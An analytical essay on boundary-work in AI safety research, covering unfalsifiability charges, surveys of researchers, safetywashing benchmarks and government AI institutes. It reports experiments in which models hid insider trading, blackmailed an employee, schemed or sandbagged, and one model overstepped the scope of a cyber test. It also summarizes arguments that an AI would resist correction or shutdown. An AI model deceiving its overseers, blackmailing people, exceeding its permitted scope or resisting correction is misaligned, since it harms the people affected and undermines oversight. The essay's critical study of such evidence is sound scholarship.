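The charge of unfalsifiability is wrong if taken literally. An obedient superintelligence built with today's methods would disprove the prediction that such a system would escape human control. Nobody can safely run that test, but the same is true of forecasts of nuclear winter, which physicists still study.

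A better version of the charge resembles Hamilton's complaint about Combe. People who fear AI can count a model's bad behavior in a test as evidence of danger, and explain good behavior by saying that the model recognized the test and hid its intentions. They may sometimes be right. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concedes in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. But if no amount of good behavior could reassure a researcher, that researcher would be practicing an "estimative" science like Combe's.

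Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a more detailed criticism in *AI going rogue?* They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found bold claims with little support, and many definitions of uncontrollable AI that depend on consciousness or sentience, which outsiders can't observe. In their view, nobody can prove or disprove the futures these papers describe, and readers can only judge how plausible they are.

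That fairly describes some of the papers they quote, one of which divides the future of AI at the moment machines acquire "self-consciousness". But the usual argument for catastrophe doesn't require a conscious machine. The restriction to peer-reviewed papers also left out most of the experiments that bear on the argument, since the researchers who run them seldom publish in journals. And Bareis and colleagues name Andreessen among those who helped bring the existential-risk agenda into US policymaking, which is odd because he is one of its loudest opponents.

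The three arguments that Swoboda and colleagues examine don't include unfalsifiability, but their summary of the case for catastrophe suggests an answer to it, because people can check its steps separately:

- It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI system to do.
- Almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources.
- AI that improves AI could quickly surpass human abilities.
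- A system with the wrong goal would therefore resist correction, and a superintelligent one would succeed.

Researchers can already study whether models pursue goals nobody intended, whether they interfere with attempts to shut them down, and how much they speed up AI research. But researchers cannot yet test whether a superintelligent system would succeed.

People who disagree about extinction mostly disagree about such steps. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast in *Why They Disagree*. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, agree on what AI can do now and agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They differ on how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from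 a failure. Evidence can eventually settle such questions, though perhaps too late to be useful.

### Who may judge?

Many existential-risk researchers have chosen a narrower group to judge their work than academia would, whereas Combe wanted a wider one than the anatomists would accept. According to the publication Transformer, whose main funder also pays for much of the field, some publish first on the web forum LessWrong or its selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Existing members must trust a researcher before they can join the Alignment Forum, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. When the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

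They also have better reasons. Even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI, and overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. Companies publish quickly too, but a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Peer review also doesn't guarantee quality, since all 81 of the papers that Bareis and colleagues found inadequate had passed it.

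Other critics cite the views of AI researchers as a whole. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 answers, 3.4 percent named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the focus of AI safety on "long-term, speculative risks". Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers, "Our survey suggests not".

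The figure can't support that answer, because the question allowed only one worry. A researcher who thinks extinction is impossible could write "misinformation", but so could one who thinks extinction has a 10 percent chance and is certain that AI will spread misinformation. No worry drew more than 10.6 percent of the answers. Bias drew 4.5 percent, which doesn't mean that the other 95.5 percent think bias is imaginary.

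The 3.4 percent also excludes the separate "alignment and control" category (4.0 percent) and smaller ones for advanced AI and human disempowerment. Karanam, who coded most of the answers, acknowledges that the headline figure "doesn't tell the full story".

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about the risk. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as if they had special access to the future. That is a good reason not to rely on the answers as forecasts, but they are still evidence of what the respondents believe.

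### Making the risk observable

Safety researchers can answer the charge of speculation more directly by producing the behavior they predict. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's August 2026 meeting, examines how experiments make speculative risks "tangible" through behavioral signatures, microcosms, existence proofs and stress tests. An existence proof shows that a behavior is possible. In one, a model managing a fictional stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and hid this from its manager. In a stress test, a model acting as a company's assistant learned from an email that an employee was having an affair, and blackmailed him.

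*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares such work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers reported impressive results, such as a chimpanzee named Washoe who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realizing it.

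Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers don't want. Some of the evidence is anecdotal. In one study, models gave wrong answers when told to, which may show only that they follow instructions. In another, on cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might just be bad ones. The blackmail scenario left the model no other way to reach its goal. Summerfield and colleagues also object to words such as "pretending", because they imply that a model has an identity of its own to hide.

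The criticism from Summerfield and colleagues does not amount to what Gieryn calls expulsion. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and they want better experiments because they take the risks seriously. To improve the evidence, they recommend control conditions, clearer theories and counts of how often a behavior occurs.

Researchers who run these experiments accept much of the criticism but reply that the need for controls depends on the claim. They need controls to estimate how often a model will misbehave in normal use. By Popper's logic, though, one clear violation, even in a contrived setting, is enough to refute the safety claim that a model always follows its developer's rules.

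By late 2026 there was also evidence from a test not designed to provoke misconduct. The UK institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve data from a simulated network, with its cybersecurity safeguards turned off and access to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. This answers the complaint about fictional scenarios better than the blackmail study does, though overstepping during an assigned task doesn't necessarily mean the model was scheming against the people who assigned it.

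It also falls far short of a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

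Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also rated the catastrophic risk as low, but judged it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Andreessen had asked how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. Early warning thresholds are an attempt to answer that question, and outsiders with access to the data can now dispute whether a model has crossed one.

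### Did the losers lose on the evidence?

Gieryn explains the anatomists' campaign by what they stood to lose. Phrenology threatened their reputations, Combe's appeals to the public undermined their authority, and his religious claims might have turned the churches against other scientists. This may be true, but phrenology was also wrong, since bumps on the skull don't reveal character and the cerebellum is not the seat of sexual desire. The anatomists would have had the same interests if Combe had been right, so they can't fully explain why his theory failed.

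Later events strengthen the objection. Gieryn notes that scientists took some of Gall's ideas into physiological psychology without admitting Combe, which protected the anatomists' position. This may explain why Combe stayed outside, but it takes the evidence to explain why scientists kept the idea that different parts of the brain do different things and dropped the skull bumps. Physicists may have had budgets to protect from cold fusion, but anyone who confirmed it could have expected fame and money, and many laboratories tried. Gieryn himself says that neither strains nor interests alone can explain the successful ideologies of science, but he proposes combining the two, which still leaves out whether the rival's claims were true.

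Laudan's advice to ask whether a claim is well supported, instead of whether it is science, avoids this problem. He applied it to a 1982 case in which a federal judge in Arkansas struck down a law on teaching creationism, partly on the ground that creationism is unfalsifiable. Laudan had no sympathy for creationism, but he thought the judge was wrong to call it unfalsifiable, since creationists make testable claims about the age of the earth and tests have refuted them.

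Following his advice on AI would mean judging several claims separately instead of giving a single verdict. There is good evidence that models sometimes deceive people and break rules. There is little evidence that any model of mid-2026 could cause a catastrophe by itself, and the evidence about what a superintelligent system would do is mostly indirect.

Most people can't weigh that evidence and have to decide whom to trust. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) that their colleagues should help. Sociologists had spent decades showing how experts acquire authority, without saying who deserves it. Collins and Evans proposed a normative theory of who should count as an expert. They distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with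 the people who do it.

Neither kind requires a degree. One of their examples is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in northwest England. After the Chernobyl accident, government scientists wrongly ignored what these farmers knew about their land and flocks. Some people would still not qualify as experts under the theory, including Combe's lecture audiences. By this standard, a self-taught forum writer who runs good experiments on language models may know more about scheming than a professor of computer vision does, and a poll of AI researchers in general would include many people with no special knowledge of the question.

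Sheila Jasanoff and Brian Wynne, who study the place of science in public life, objected in 2003 that Collins and Evans start too late. Somebody has to decide what the question is before anyone can pick the relevant experts, and people often disagree about the question itself. Machine-learning researchers are the obvious people to ask whether models deceive their evaluators, but many others have a claim to be heard on which of AI's harms deserve public money.

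Constructivists, who study how scientific knowledge depends on social processes, also warn against using today's verdict to explain an old dispute, because nobody had that verdict at the time. This is sound advice, but historians can still consider the evidence people had at the time. Combe, for example, knew of Hamilton's experiments and had a poor answer to them.

Hamilton later beat Combe to a professorship, so he had something to gain from Combe's disgrace. That is a reason to check his measurements, but it doesn't show that he was wrong to call phrenology a pseudoscience. Similarly, neither Andreessen's investments nor the money that worried philanthropists give to safety research shows whether the danger of extinction is real.

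## Protecting autonomy: companies, governments and the definition of safety research

Once scientists have public money, the people who provide it want a say in how it is used. Scientists respond to that pressure with protection of autonomy, the last of Gieryn's three forms of boundary-work. His example is a 1982 report on whether American research was helping the Soviet military.

### The Academy's two descriptions of research

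Officials in the Reagan administration believed the Soviet Union was using American science to build better weapons, and began restricting what researchers could tell foreigners. In August 1982 the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers on the program of an optics meeting in San Diego. The papers were unclassified, but some had possible military uses and Soviet scientists planned to attend. A month later, a National Academy of Sciences panel with members from science, industry and government responded with the report *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

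The panel described university research as the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake. It said scientists publish theories and findings about nature, not "recipes" for making hardware. It argued that controls on universities would slow American research and do little for security, because the Soviets had gained far more from legal purchases of equipment, espionage and illegal trade than from universities. But the panel also told legislators that the country's military and economic strength depended on university research, and hinted that they were paying too little for it. In making that case, it said the distinction between basic and applied research was "becoming less relevant" at the cutting edge.

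Gieryn argues that this ambiguity let the panel ask for both freedom from controls and money for research. A sharp line between basic research and technology would have protected scientists from controls, but it would also have made research look like a luxury when the administration wanted to cut the science budget. With no line, research would have looked worth funding, but also worth controlling. Gieryn doesn't accuse the panel of bad faith, since basic knowledge does become useful technology with time.

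The report fits this account less neatly than Gieryn's summary suggests. He quotes the panel as opposing restrictions on "any area of university research". In the executive summary, the sentence continues "be it basic or applied" and then makes an exception for technologies that meet four criteria: they are developing quickly, have military or dual uses, would give the Soviets a significant near-term benefit, and are unavailable from countries with weaker controls. So the panel's rule did not depend on the distinction between basic and applied research.

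The introduction to the National Academies report also presents the argument for controls, which was that high-tech weapons were bringing military work and scientific research closer together. For a small "gray area", the panel would let contracts bar citizens of certain countries from projects and give the funding agency 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript. A panel that cared only about scientists' independence might have conceded less, although it might also have made a small concession to avoid a larger one.

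The outcome was still undecided when Gieryn's paper appeared. In 1985 President Reagan issued a directive that left federally funded "fundamental research" unrestricted unless the government classified it. The directive counted applied research as fundamental if scientists would ordinarily publish the results. Scientists got much of what they wanted, but their protection depended on whether the work was published or proprietary, and had little to do with whether it was pure or applied.

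### Safety and capabilities inside AI companies

AI companies make a similar pair of claims about safety research and capabilities research (work that expands what AI systems can do). Gieryn did not write about these companies, so the comparison is an interpretation.

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains both claims. OpenAI expected to publish less of its research over time while sharing more of its safety work, which assumes that people can distinguish safety work from other research. It also said that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocating safety would not be enough. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it generally kept capabilities research private because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems", meaning the most advanced ones, which must be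 built before anyone can study them.

Each claim is useful to a company. If safety research is separate, the company can offer it as a public good and recruit people who would refuse to work on capabilities. If safety research needs frontier models, the company can explain why it builds a technology it considers dangerous. As with the Academy's claims, both can be true. A method for detecting deception differs from a method for training models more cheaply, and some dangerous behavior may appear only in very capable models.

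The parallel is imperfect, though. The Academy's panel could blame spies and exporters for the military use of research. An AI company both does the research and sells the product, so it has to separate the two within its own staff and sometimes within a single project. Anthropic's essay even had a category called "alignment capabilities", for training methods that make models more helpful as well as more honest and harmless. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can pull its rivals toward safer practices, but he also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which he would have no reason to point out if he relied on ambiguity.

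Some alignment researchers think the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has eroded. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that it has lost most of its meaning. One of the essay's examples is WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Colleagues defended it as alignment work, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI. Another example is Amodei's own work at OpenAI, where he led the push to build larger language models, partly by arguing that they would help alignment research.

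The essay also quotes a defense by Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgments of their answers. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect with simpler training. He adds that avoiding the method would have led people to underestimate AI, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. The essay replies that this argument can defend speeding up almost anything, as long as one assumes that something else will hold progress back.

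That is a good reason to distrust the argument as a general excuse, but it doesn't show that Christiano was wrong about this case, and nobody can test what would have happened if 2022 had gone differently. It also doesn't show that the line is meaningless, since anyone who complains that researchers crossed it must have some idea of where it was.

### Measuring the line

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such arguments with a measurement. They define safetywashing as presenting capability gains as progress on safety, and examined how closely scores on safety benchmarks, or standard tests, follow a model's general ability.

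They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71 percent of the variation and served as each model's capabilities score. They then correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are reversed.

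| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are missing | −0.37 |
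| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The first four safety benchmarks correlated more strongly with general ability than the capability benchmarks did with one another (about 0.68 on average). A developer could raise those safety scores just by training a bigger model. But sycophancy got worse as models became more capable.

Ren and colleagues propose to define AI safety research by goals that are empirically separable from general progress in capabilities. This demarcation criterion would change which work counts as safety research. Most of the bias benchmarks meet it, but it counts against scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that outperform them, at least in the form researchers then tested, although they note its popularity among effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

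The criterion is more useful for finding neglected problems than for defining safety. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, they are safer in that respect, even if nobody did any safety research. A comparison across models also doesn't show whether a particular technique makes a given model safer. Ren and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem with the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The score can fairly compare techniques on one model, but across models it mostly reflects accuracy.

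Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, that the result can also depend on how researchers score a benchmark. They studied R-Judge, which tests whether models can tell if an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Its correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.71 when they gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they counted just the safe records that a model correctly cleared. The second figure had been 0.85 when they had only nine models, so small samples can mislead.

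*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, which is meant to measure bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Yet this accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. Ren and colleagues had warned about a similar BBQ score two years earlier. Companies may use it out of habit, but with so many tests to choose from, they have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as evidence of safety.

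### Lines that governments draw

Governments also draw boundaries when they decide what a public body should fund or test. Gieryn devotes a chapter of his later book to two occasions when the US Congress separated natural from social science.

The first was the debate over creating the National Science Foundation after the Second World War. Some bills included a division for social science. Opponents said that nobody agreed on what social science was and that it overlapped with politics and ideology. The Senate voted to remove the division in 1946. The 1950 law that created the foundation listed several natural sciences and "other sciences", which let the foundation fund some social research without drawing attention to it.

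In the 1960s Senator Fred Harris proposed a foundation for social science, separate from the National Science Foundation. The difference between social and natural science had kept social scientists out in 1946, but supporters of the new foundation now had a reason to stress it. They could argue that social science dealt with controversial public problems and needed a funder that would take them on. Other social scientists feared that leaving the National Science Foundation would cost them their standing as scientists. Congress did not create the new foundation, but in 1968 it added the social sciences by name to the National Science Foundation's charter.

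In 2025 the British and American governments redefined the scope of their AI safety institutes. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February. The announcement said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as priorities. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

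In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, look for hidden foreign influence in rivals' AI systems, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

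As in 1946, politicians left out subjects they found too political. Each government said or implied that research on bias was not its institute's job. Neither called the research unscientific, which would have been a stronger claim, though the difference may matter little to a researcher who needs funding. Political bias also remained on the American agenda. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it measured how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

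In late 2026 both institutes still had their new names, but governments were still interested in the risks that "safety" used to cover. Researchers at the British institute continued to study scheming. In the United States, Quartz (2026) reported in June that President Trump had signed an executive order calling for voluntary government access to models before their release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to make evaluation by CAISI mandatory. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend heavily on CAISI's staffing. According to Amodei, the White House has also advocated placing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

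### Who should write the rules?

Amodei wants Congress to go further. His November 2026 essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would place evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's. The laws would also limit how quickly AI could be used to build better AI, and slow the development of the most advanced systems. He suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and that the government be able to block training or releases. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

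David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*), which means that companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but the bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and he thought it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*). Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

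Amodei's proposal fits poorly with what Gieryn calls protection of autonomy. The Academy's panel wanted to keep officials out of laboratories, whereas Amodei invites them in and would let them stop his company's work. Sacks's alternative protects developers' autonomy better, because they would decide how to make their models safe. But it does not protect them from blame, which the panel also wanted.

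Sacks alleges something closer to monopolization, or shutting competitors out. Physicians, for example, accepted licensing laws that restricted them but also kept rivals from practicing. Similarly, an AI company could give up some freedom and gain a protected market. Karpf (2026) raises a related worry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking whether the industry should police itself when the company proposing the rules is ahead of its competitors.

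The evidence for Sacks's charge is mixed. Audits are a heavier burden for a start-up than for Anthropic, and a fixed computing threshold will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. But a compulsory wait would most hurt the company with the strongest model, and Karpf thinks Anthropic is ahead. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day, so the plan is unlikely to favor Anthropic alone, though it could favor all three over everyone else.

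The evidence on Anthropic's own conduct is mixed. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed training. Earlier that month, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before.

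In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Anthropic proposed that federal law should override state law only on "specific safety functions", which exclude child safety and consumer protection. A broader definition of safety would let one federal law displace more state laws, so it would better suit a company trying to escape regulation. Under Anthropic's narrow definition, its products would remain subject to state rules on child safety and consumer protection.
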